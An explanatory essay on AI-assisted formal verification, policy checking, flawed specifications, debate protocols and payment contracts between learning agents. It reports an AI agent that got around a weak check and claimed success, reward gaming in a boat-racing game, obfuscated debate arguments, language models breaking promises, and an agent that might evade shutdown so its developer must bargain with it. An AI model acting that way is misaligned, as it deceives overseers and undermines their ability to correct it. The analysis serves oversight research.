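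The fourth row is an important limit. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* explains that the researchers assumed certain cryptographic functions to be secure and did not check their code. In the simplified ratchet, H would be such a function. If a fault in its code made it return its input unchanged, every key would be the same, and a thief who copied k₅ could read the entire conversation. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that H meets its contract.

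Proofs about the cryptographic functions themselves can close some of these gaps. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes such proofs for code that implements the SHA-3 hash function and ML-KEM, a key-agreement standard meant to resist quantum computers. Joining these proofs to the Signal ones would require the contracts to match and the binary to contain the verified functions.

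The researchers also left out group chats and the rest of the Signal app. They verified a Linux build of libsignal, which iPhones do not run. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the proofs reach the exact code running on devices, but that claim is too broad, at least for iPhones. Libsignal also cannot protect a message from other software that reads it before encryption, so an attacker could add code to the app that copies messages without changing the library.

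### Putting old bugs back

To test whether the method could distinguish good code from bad, the researchers took two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed and put them back into an isolated copy of the code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

A proof that the buggy code is insecure shows that the code is at fault, whereas a failed attempt to verify it might only mean that the proof was too hard for the agents. The proof of insecurity also provides some evidence about the specifications, since a specification too weak to exclude either bug would have allowed the altered code to pass.

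But two bugs test a 26,000-line trusted base in only two places, and the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. Bugs chosen by outsiders would better test whether the specifications have gaps. The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the current version, as one would expect if the properties hold, but this result is not evidence about the code that the researchers left out.

### Four weeks and twenty person-years

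The verification took four weeks. Tom's Hardware gives twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, the two best-known examples of verified software. These figures make sense only as person-years, the total working time of everyone involved, since the seL4 team published its main proof in 2009, only a few years after starting.

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification says. CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and others, is a compiler for the C language. Its proof shows that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program, provided that the source program has a defined meaning. People wrote both sets of proofs with interactive tools, by guiding the computer through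 the difficult steps.

AlphaProof Code has nine authors. Had all of them worked full-time for the four weeks, that would still come to less than one person-year. The saving looks enormous, but several things make it hard to measure:

- Google has not disclosed what the computing cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026).
- The researchers had a head start. Signal and two other organisations launched a public project in April 2026 to verify the protocol and the app in Lean, and there were already proofs about smaller portions of the code.
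- The theorems differ. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's code does, while the Signal proofs cover chosen security properties.
- The four weeks do not include the work of building Gemini, Lean and Lean's mathematical library, although the earlier teams also relied on tools that others had built.

Other projects also suggest that the cost has fallen. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* estimates a cost of a few dollars per line of the cryptographic code being verified, with large differences between algorithms and models. Agents wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6. Their proofs were wordier than human ones, but only 14 were longer than 500 lines.

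*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved CompCert from its original proof language to Lean in six weeks. This was a smaller task than creating CompCert, because the agents had a finished compiler, its specifications and a complete proof to follow. Much of the original six person-years went into working those out.

### Bugs in verified software

Tom's Hardware calls seL4 and CompCert "bulletproof" in practical terms, at least for the inputs they control. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) gives reason for more caution. It looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers and that each came with a machine-checked proof.

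Through code review and testing, Fonseca and his co-authors found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, files and clients | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. In one system, the network could deliver the same message twice, although the proof assumed it never would. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols themselves, which are hard to get right. The proofs protected the parts they covered, and the bugs were at the boundaries of those parts.

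Most of the 16 bugs concern the boundary between verified code and everything else, though the sample is small and all three systems were prototypes that hadn't been hardened by years of use. Every verified program has such a boundary. DeepMind's researchers worked on the binary, so their proof covers the compiler's output. They also described memory and system calls formally, so the proof covers the code that uses them. The boundary now lies at the definitions of the processor and operating system and the contracts for the cryptographic functions, and Fonseca's results suggest looking for bugs there first.

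Flaws reported in 2026 were often in the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in a language called SPARK. One component, an encoder for post-quantum cryptography, was correct for only one of the standard's parameter sets, and the proof did not reveal this. Another had a transposition error in how it derived its keys but still passed every proof obligation. Testing can easily miss such an error if both ends of a conversation run the same code, because both make the same mistake and can still communicate.

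There is also a dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library that its developer has partly verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. The developer replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software then claimed three such bugs, two of them in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM. This account comes from one side of a bitter argument. If the claim is right, part of the disagreement may be over whether an error in the specification counts as a bug in verified code.

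AI agents can get around the checks on their work, a risk that earlier teams hardly had to consider. One agent in the SPARK project did this with a weak check and reported success. DeepMind's prover agents could not finish a job by weakening its goal, because a proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it against the specification that people had approved. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, AI agents write every theory, proof and line of code for a set of small checkers that re-examine solvers' results. People review the specifications but not the code or proofs, and the agents that implement the specifications cannot change them afterwards. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* acknowledges that verification of the finished checkers relies on z3, which leaves a familiar weakness in the project's trusted base.

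## Access rules and specifications written by language models

Language models now write formal rules as well as proofs about them. They helped Chaudhuri and colleagues draft the specifications for Signal, and one step of ContrAgent uses a model to draft contracts. A proof checker cannot check whether a draft expresses what people wanted, because it checks only the proof of the statement it is given. Other programs can compare the draft with an earlier version, a separate requirement or a second draft, and show people where the two differ.

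### Searching for an input that breaks a rule

The Common Expression Language (CEL) is a small language from Google for writing conditions, such as those that determine which requests a server should accept. Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* describes how to use it in access policies for Agent Gateway, a service that controls what AI agents connect to. One condition tests whether a request's destination path begins with "/v1/statements".

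In August 2026 Google released a framework for verifying CEL rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) explains that an AI agent can write a policy that passes every existing test and still fails on other inputs. The framework translates the rule into logic and passes it to z3, a solver with recorded bugs, as noted in the discussion of the Signal proofs.

Suppose an engineer writes a condition on network ports, the numbers that direct traffic to different programs on a computer:

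port > 1024 ∨ port ≤ 80

The engineer believes that every request meets it. To check this, the framework asks z3 for a port that makes the condition false, which means that both halves have to be false:

port ≤ 1024 ∧ port > 80

The solver can find a counterexample without trying every port. The lowest whole number above 80 is 81, which is also below 1024, so the tool prints 81 as its counterexample. Every other port from 81 to 1024 fails too, including 443, which carries most encrypted web traffic. If the condition had been "port > 80 ∨ port ≤ 80", a counterexample would have to be both above 80 and not above it. The solver would find this contradiction and report that the condition holds for all ports. Solvers split longer conditions into cases, much as the ACAS Xu verifiers did with ReLU units, and discard the contradictory ones.

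The engineer still has to decide whether the gap is a mistake. A condition that is true for every port restricts nothing, so if its purpose was to keep traffic off ports 81 to 1024, the reported violation is what the engineer wanted. The text of Google's example also describes a low port as "under 80", while the formula includes port 80. The solver cannot detect this small mismatch because it receives only the formula.

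The framework can also check a policy against a requirement with an assumption and a guarantee, like the contracts for aircraft and cars. In Google's example, a policy decides which programs may run on a company's servers. It admits a request if the program has special privileges and is going into production, or if the request has approval or comes from an administrator. The requirement's assumption is that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and its guarantee is that the policy refuses the request. The tool finds a violation, in which the policy admits a privileged production request that has no approval and comes from someone who belongs to no group. The policy should have admitted privileged production requests only if they also had approval or came from an administrator.

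When a suspected violation depends on a custom function that the framework cannot translate, the tool reports "Inconclusive". Google says that every violation the tool does report is therefore a real bug. The framework limits how deeply it searches nested data, so a "Verified" result may not cover data nested beyond that limit, even though Google's announcement promises certainty over an infinite range of inputs.

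### Comparing two versions of a rule

AI agents often change existing rules, which gives the solver something to compare the result with. Google's example is a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production:

(prod ∧ port = 80) ∨ (prod ∧ port = 443)

An agent shortens it to

prod ∧ port = 80 ∨ port = 443.

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the shorter rule allows port 443 everywhere. The framework reports that the versions differ and gives port 443 outside production as the counterexample. When the shorter rule has brackets around the two port conditions, the framework reports that the versions are equivalent.

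To determine whether a revision is stricter or looser, the solver searches for a request that only the new version allows, and then for one that only the old version allows.

| New version | Only the new version allows | Only the old version allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports 80 and 443 in production | nothing | nothing | equivalent |
| Port 443 in production | nothing | port 80 in production | stricter |
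| Port 80 in production, port 443 anywhere | port 443 outside production | nothing | looser |
| Ports 443 and 8443 in production | port 8443 in production | port 80 in production | neither |

A company could accept equivalent revisions automatically and send looser ones to a person for review. It is less clear how to handle stricter revisions, because they can lock out people who need access.

Amazon Web Services runs a service that makes such comparisons for Cedar, its open-source language for access policies. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids certain requests, and a request succeeds if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does. Adding a "permit" policy therefore never makes the set stricter, and adding a "forbid" policy never makes it looser. Editing a policy's conditions can make the set stricter or looser.

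*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five analyses from this service. Two check whether a set of policies denies every request or allows every request. The other three compare two sets to check whether they allow the same requests, whether they allow no request in common, or whether one allows everything the other does. In one example, an online learning platform has a policy that lets all users take introductory computer science courses. The analysis that checks whether this policy denies every request returns a counterexample in which Alice takes a course called "Lean 101". The solver's raw output also made one course category its own ancestor, which Cedar does not allow. SymCert repairs such details so that the counterexample is a request that could occur.

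Torlak proved in Lean that the analyses miss no violations and raise no false alarms, provided that the solver is correct. Modelling all five analyses and proving them correct took one working day, after more than 600 hours of work on the framework. The proof supports the production code only indirectly, because the production service runs a separate Rust version, which developers test daily against the Lean version with random inputs. A demonstration tool based on the Lean version found possible mistakes, including redundant policies, in three of eight example applications.

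Other companies combine these tools with language models. Sondera (2026), which sells controls for AI agents, announced a system that turns written policies into Cedar rules, checks each rule with a theorem prover and tests it with simulated attacks. On a medical benchmark, the rules blocked all 99 unsafe attempts to write data. This figure, which comes from a press release, concerns attacks on the rules and doesn't show whether the rules match the written policy.

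### Intentions that nobody has written down

Suppose a company's handbook contains the sentence "Refunds over €500 need a manager's approval", and a model turns it into

amount > 500 → approved.

An employee then pays the same customer €300 twice without approval. The draft rule allows this, and a solver won't detect the problem unless someone has written a requirement about totals. If a model later simplifies the rule, the solver can prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one, but the new version will still allow both payments.

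The company could ask the model to write a separate requirement, then check the rule against it. But the model may interpret the handbook the same way both times, and then the rule will match the requirement even if that interpretation is wrong. Solvers are good at finding contradictions and unintended changes because these are relations between formal statements. They can't compare the rule with what a manager intends until somebody states that intention.

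### Specifications that useless programs satisfy

A specification for a whole program is usually harder to write than an access rule, and one that is too weak can look complete. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and a model writes the specification "no number in the output is larger than the next". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will accept a proof of this. Stronger drafts can still have gaps, as the input [3, 1, 3] shows:

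| Specification | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [ ] |
| It is also as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains the same values as the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| It is in ascending order, and each value occurs as often as in the input | none, since only [1, 3, 3] qualifies |

Even the last specification is wrong if the user wanted the largest number first.

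Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, found this problem in their own data. They use "vericoding" to mean having a model write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models. In September 2025, at least one model succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus use solvers to find much of the proof automatically, while in Lean the model has to guide the proof more closely.

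Bursuc and colleagues then inspected a random sample of the successes by hand. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations from a different language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model's proof was valid but solved a different task from the one intended. A language model had already checked the translations against their sources but missed some of the errors.

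### Comparing a draft with a hidden reference

CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, also tests whether a model can write the specification. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, had people write a reference specification in Lean for each problem. One of the paper's authors, Swarat Chaudhuri, later worked on the Signal proofs. For each problem, the model has to:

1. write a specification from a description in English, without seeing the reference
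2. prove that its specification is equivalent to the reference
3. write a program
4. prove that the program satisfies the reference

The first sorting specification above would fail at step 2, because a program that returns an empty list satisfies it but not a correct reference. Thakur and colleagues also wanted to avoid the opposite fault, a specification that spells out the algorithm so the model only has to copy it.

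In 2025 the best systems completed all four steps for one problem out of 161. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with newer agents and, using Claude Opus 4.6, completed all four steps for 59 problems. Better models explain only part of the increase, because the agents also had better tools and were not held to the original ten-minute limit. On the last two steps alone, GPT-5.4 solved 105 problems. The nine models tested on the vericoding benchmark, which included CLEVER's specifications, had together solved 13.

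The same audit found that half of the references were wrong. The agents identified faults in 80 of the 161, and Thakur and colleagues accepted every one of these findings. People had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and 15 minutes reviewing it. In 12 cases, Lean applied the logical operators in a different order from the one the writer had in mind, as in the port rule. In another 15, the writer had used "and" where the specification needed "if". For the request "if the list is not empty, return its largest element", this mistake gives

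the list is not empty ∧ the result is its largest element,

which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. Other references simply misinterpreted the description.

Trying to write a verified program exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of them, so a successful proof is weak evidence that the specification was right.

The equivalence test also rejected reasonable specifications. Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems but could prove only 67 of them equivalent to the reference. The agents judged validity themselves and Sosso and colleagues then inspected those judgements, so it is a softer standard than proven equivalence. In 13 problems, the reference was sound but the description allowed another reading, most often about inputs at the edge of the permitted range. In a second run, with more detailed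 instructions, Claude failed to match the reference for 105 problems, so Sosso and colleagues asked it to list every reasonable reading of each. It produced 290 specifications, and only 15 proved equivalent to the reference.

The test can also accept two specifications that disagree, because it checks whether the same programs satisfy both on all inputs. Suppose no output can satisfy either specification for the empty list, but for all other lists one requires ascending order and the other descending. No program satisfies either specification, so CLEVER counts them as equivalent. Two of Claude's equivalence proofs had this defect. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing specifications separately for each input, or requiring a program that satisfies each one.

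*VERINA* (2025), another benchmark for verified programs, raises the more basic objection that developers outside a benchmark have no correct reference to compare with.

### Reviewing a draft without a reference

Someone reviewing the refund rule could ask a model to translate the formula back into ordinary language. A faithful translation would be "A manager must approve any single refund above €500", and the word "single" might remind the reviewer of the two €300 payments. This method doesn't require the reviewer to know any logic. It should also catch a program that sorts in the wrong direction. It works less well if the model has seen the handbook, because the model may repeat the original sentence instead of describing the formula, so the reviewer should give the formula alone to a different model. Even then, the reviewer has to work out what the rule would allow in practice.

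A solver can supply those consequences. It might show the reviewer a case in which one customer receives two €300 refunds without approval, and the reviewer only has to judge whether that is acceptable. Choosing which cases to show is difficult because a rule can permit an unlimited number of them, and most are uninteresting.

Independent drafts help a reviewer decide what a rule should say. If one draft limits single refunds and another limits each customer's daily total, the solver can look for a refund that one allows and the other forbids. The reviewer then decides whether that refund should be allowed, which rules out at least one draft. The CLEVER audit gives some support for comparing specifications, because doing so exposed many faults that proofs about programs had missed. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote their own specifications and compared them with the references. Of the 81 problems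 the audit classed as flawed, GPT-5.4 found fault with the reference in 76 and Kimi in 62. They also objected to 8 of the 80 sound problems, but five of those had ambiguous descriptions. Comparison can't reveal an omission that every draft shares, such as a failure to cover refunds paid as vouchers.

### Having two models argue

Two models could also debate whether a draft is right, with a person judging. In earlier proposals, one debater breaks a large claim into smaller ones and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the person to judge. The person might then only have to decide whether two refunds on the same day count as one, without reading the whole specification.

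A dishonest debater can defeat this procedure with an obfuscated argument. For example, suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains none. The opponent can quickly verify that the number is not prime, but cannot find an interval that contains a factor because no known method factors such numbers fast enough. The opponent therefore loses despite knowing that one of the claims is false.

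Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent does not have to find the flaw. They call the debaters Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns more points the more likely he considers her answer.
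2. Alice breaks the question into smaller ones and states whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the smaller questions, which together imply a new probability for the larger one. On average, Alice gains points if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
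4. Alice chooses one of the smaller questions, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that question. Later rounds carry more points.
5. In the final round, a person's judgement takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Suppose Alice claims that a specification handles ten groups of cases correctly. Both debaters know that it gets one group wrong, but neither can tell which. Bob gives each group a 90 percent chance of being right, and no chance that all ten are. Alice picks a group, claims that 90 percent is too low, and a person judges that group. Before any weighting of the rounds, she gains 0.1 points if the group is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong. Her average gain is

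0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so hiding the flaw has earned her nothing.

The main theorem covers both honest and dishonest provers. Let d be the number of rounds, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. On nearly all questions, an honest Alice can secure an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. For any strategy that Alice might use, Bob also has a strategy that keeps her average score to at most

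P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small margin. An average score close to the honest one therefore shows that Alice is usually right. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and his costs rise exponentially with the number of smaller questions per round, so that number has to stay small.

The theorem assumes that the question has a proof that can be split into pieces a person can judge correctly. An honest Alice must also be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, and her argument must be stable. An argument is stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of the studies show this has a ρ of 4. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem, which relied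 on a faulty definition of stability.

These assumptions suit specifications poorly. A specification is right only if it handles every case correctly, so one wrong answer among q smaller questions can change the conclusion, and ρ is as large as q. When ρ is much smaller than q, Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that debate takes less work than checking the whole argument. One bad behaviour is enough to prove a specification wrong, but a critic who has found one can show it to the reviewer without a debate. When a description has two defensible readings, as in the 13 CLEVER problems, the debate has no correct answer to find until somebody chooses between them. It might still help bring that choice to a person's attention.

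No published experiment appears to have tested models debating a disputed specification. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' results are theoretical, and the earlier experiments they cite mostly used standard question sets, with language models as both debaters and judges. A good starting point would be the CLEVER audit, which identified 80 faulty references that the benchmark's creators have confirmed. Debate would be worth using if it helped people recognise those references more reliably than a single model's review does.

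## Payment contracts between learning agents

ContrAgent and the Airlock enforce a contract by rejecting actions that would break it. This requires control over everything the agent can do, and there may be nobody with that control when two agents belong to different companies. A payment contract leaves both agents free to act but changes what they gain from their actions. An agent that harms the other owes it a payment, and a large enough payment makes the harmful action unprofitable.

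*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applied this idea to reinforcement learning agents, like the ones that learned to run the water tank. When several such agents learn side by side, each trying to increase its own reward, they can settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off, which economists call a social dilemma.

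### A prisoner's dilemma with a payment

Two agents, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with 1 each.

Suppose they first sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 2. If both defect, the payments cancel.

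| A | B | Rewards without the contract (A, B) | Rewards with the contract (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| cooperates | defects | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| defects | cooperates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| defects | defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A now earns 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. Any payment above 1 would be enough, because an agent gains only 1 by defecting without the contract. If both cooperate as expected, neither has to pay.

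Both agents have a reason to sign, since each then earns 3 instead of 1. But the agent that proposes the contract can keep most of the benefit. If A charges B a signing fee of 1.9, both still cooperate, and A earns 4.9 while B earns 1.1. B should still accept, because it would earn only 1 by refusing.

### Why the proposer wants the best total

The general result concerns Markov games. At each step of such a game, the agents observe a state s and choose a joint action a, which together determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A contract θ assigns agent i a transfer θᵢ(s, a), which is negative if the agent has to pay. The agent's reward becomes

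Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), with θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ = 0.

The transfers add up to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any. One agent proposes a contract at the start, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The transfers then happen automatically. An agent cannot break such a contract, because the contract forbids no action and no agent can withhold a payment.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts produces the highest possible total reward, provided that the agents observe the full state and can choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy from any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

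To see why it holds, let W be the highest possible total and dⱼ what agent j expects to earn without a contract.

1. Agent j rejects any contract that would give it less than dⱼ. The proposer can therefore earn at most W minus the sum of the other agents' dⱼ.
2. The proposer can get as close to this maximum as it likes. It proposes a contract that makes every departure from the best joint behaviour very expensive, and adds fixed transfers that leave each of the others with slightly more than dⱼ.
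3. If the agents were heading for a total below W, the proposer would be earning less than this contract would give it. It would gain by proposing the contract, so the agents were not in equilibrium.

The proposer keeps whatever is left after giving the others enough to sign, so it benefits from making the total as large as possible. The theorem does not require a fair division, so a split of 4.9 and 1.1 satisfies it as well as 3 each. The result can also fail if several agents may propose contracts. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, uses a vote to choose between competing proposals. Each model designs a contract, all of them mark the ones they approve of, and the contract with the most approvals wins.

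### What the agents learned

Learning agents may not find an equilibrium even if one exists, so Christoffersen and colleagues also trained agents in five environments. Two are single-move games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The others simulate traffic, pollution and the use of a common resource. In the resource simulation, agents pick apples that stop growing back if too few remain, and the contract charges an agent for picking where apples are scarce. In the pollution simulation, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and the contract pays agents for cleaning it.

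The agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour in small steps. Contracts make learning harder at first, because an agent that has not yet learned how to behave under a good contract may see no benefit in it and reject it. The researchers therefore had the agents practise under many different contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), calls this method Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA).

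Agents with contracts earned more in total than agents that learned without them. However, the researchers had designed a small set of possible contracts by hand for each environment, and the agents mainly had to settle the size of the payment. The researchers had therefore solved much of the problem before training began, because they already knew which behavior caused the trouble, such as picking apples when they were scarce.

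The journal version adds that richer sets of contracts lead to higher total reward even when agents observe only part of the state, although the total may then fall short of the optimum. A richer set also gives the agents more to explore, so a designer has to weigh better possible outcomes against slower learning.

Learned estimates of reward are never exact, so a payment that is only just large enough may fail. With a payment of 1.1 in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is better by 0.1, and an agent that misjudges the difference by 0.2 could defect. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies a principal who pays learning agents to act in its interest, adds small extra payments for this reason. The method solved social dilemmas with little change to the agents' rewards, but the paper leaves cases where agents have different observations to later work.

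### What the enforcer sees and what the agent wants

The transfers depend on states and actions, so whoever applies them has to observe both. This is possible in a simulator, but in a real river an agent might collect its cleaning fee and then dump waste unseen. If the enforcer notices only half of all defections, the expected payment in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 2 to 1. Defecting then yields the same payoff as cooperating, and only a payment above 2 would restore the incentive to cooperate.

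The agents must also respond to the payments. This is likely during reinforcement learning, because the algorithm changes an agent's behaviour to increase its reward, including any payments. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so information about a payment may reach it only through its instructions, and its other aims may outweigh the payment. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which language models behaved as if maximising expected utility, but cautions that nobody can be sure what AI agents are optimising. *CoopEval* also notes that people often cannot transfer utility, because an item that one party treasures may be worth little to another.

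A payment contract is a weaker safeguard than a monitor, which can stop even a hijacked agent. An attacker who controls the agent would ignore a penalty of 2, particularly if the agent's owner has to pay it.

### Contracts that cannot list everything

The requirement of a sufficiently rich set of contracts is also hard to meet. Economists use the term "complete contingent contract" for an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can rarely write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete because it omits exceptions the parties probably want, such as excusing the seller if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer if the peas are rotten. Nobody can foresee every such event, and covering even the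 foreseeable ones takes time. Some facts cannot go into a contract because a court could never verify them. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function has the same gaps for the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle a group of targets without finishing the race. This is a specification error, like the midnight gap in the spending limit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors routine and largely unavoidable, so they think designers should plan for rewards that are wrong somewhere.

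Adding more payments does not always help. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A garage that pays mechanics per repair encourages them to find unnecessary repairs. Economists have shown that it can be better to weaken or omit the reward for a measurable task to protect a task that nobody can measure. A contract that pays agents for each piece of waste they remove from a river can likewise encourage them to add waste if nobody records who put it there.

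### The vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker. The robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Somebody later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person hired on the same terms, paid a fixed sum per box, walks around the vase.

The law and social norms supply what the written terms of the worker's contract leave out. A court or an employer would infer a duty not to break things, and the worker knows this. Breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or getting a bad reputation, and the worker might also feel ashamed.

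The robot has none of these supports unless someone builds them. It owns nothing that a court could take and has no career to lose. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that software agents may lack a reputation stable enough to sustain cooperation, because their owners can create and delete them at will.

Adding the missing norm to the reward would not solve the problem, because the right action depends on context. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, the robot should probably sacrifice the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn how a community would judge an action in its context, and to count a predicted judgement of wrongdoing as a loss. This loss would be a substitute for shame rather than for courts. The aim seems right, but the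 designer would still have to specify a reward that trains the agent to give the loss enough weight.

### Who may revise a contract

When a contract turns out to be wrong, people can renegotiate it. Suppose A pays B €2 an hour to clean a canal, and the canal dries up. B's cleaning is now useless, but B could earn €1 an hour elsewhere. B will give up the contract for at least €1 an hour in compensation, and A will pay up to €2 to end it, so they can agree on any amount in between. The old contract still determines B's bargaining position, though both know it no longer serves a purpose. If A had already spent money that only B's cooperation could make worthwhile, B could demand more, which economists call the hold-up problem.

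A contract can also specify who decides what happens in situations its terms don't cover. A standard result in economics is that this right should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the greater effect on the joint value. When two companies' agents make a contract, the companies would have to settle this before signing, because neither can safely let the other's agent revise the terms.

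A developer normally doesn't need an AI agent's consent to change its reward. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drawing on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguish the right to decide from the ability to put a decision into effect. If an agent can evade shutdown or hide its behaviour, its developer could have the right without the ability. The developer might then have to offer the agent more under the new reward than it would get by resisting.

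The first reward therefore affects how hard later corrections will be. An agent that treats its reward as final stands to lose from any change to it, while one that treats the reward as uncertain evidence of what people want has some reason to welcome a correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest designing initial rewards with revision in mind, but call their ideas about such capable systems speculative.

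### Objections to the analogy

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the most obvious objection to comparing AI agents with human workers, which is that workers have interests of their own, while a developer chooses what an agent is rewarded for. The developer and the agent should then have nothing to bargain over. They reply that a conflict arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want, because the agent learns to pursue the stated one. This reply is convincing for agents trained on a flawed reward, but it gives less support to the comparison with bargaining, since most agents cannot refuse a new reward or hold out for better terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also accept that the strategic reasons for leaving gaps in human contracts apply less clearly to AI agents.

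Another objection is that AI could make contracts far more complete by lowering the cost of drafting them. *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is skeptical of this. Contracts may still not cover every contingency, and a court needs evidence of a breach. According to the article, data logs, model weights and a model's own explanations are unlikely to meet legal standards of proof. This seems too pessimistic about logs of tool calls, which can record exactly what an agent did, but the worry is fair for terms that depend on an agent's intentions.

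Frydlinger and Hart, in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, propose dealing with the gaps in contracts by including widely accepted norms, such as fairness and integrity, as guiding principles. Their approach relies on most people's inclination to follow such norms, which a contract can reinforce. Experiments would have to test whether language models share that inclination.

### Language models that write their own contracts

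Wyse and colleagues had pairs of identical language models play a board game in which each player needs coloured chips to cross the board, often in the other player's colour. Players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing made them keep the promise. The six models broke 32 percent of their promises on average, with rates from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

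The players could also negotiate a contract before the game began. In one version, a program transferred the agreed chips automatically, and a player who could not supply them scored zero. In another, a language model reread the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other, the share of games in which both finished was:

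| Contract | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Enforced by a program | 79% |
| Interpreted by a language model | 46% |

The contracts usually covered too few moves to finish the game, so players still needed to make extra trades, and those with plain-language contracts made fewer of them. Weaker agreements do not seem to explain the poor result for interpreted contracts, since both kinds covered about the same number of moves.

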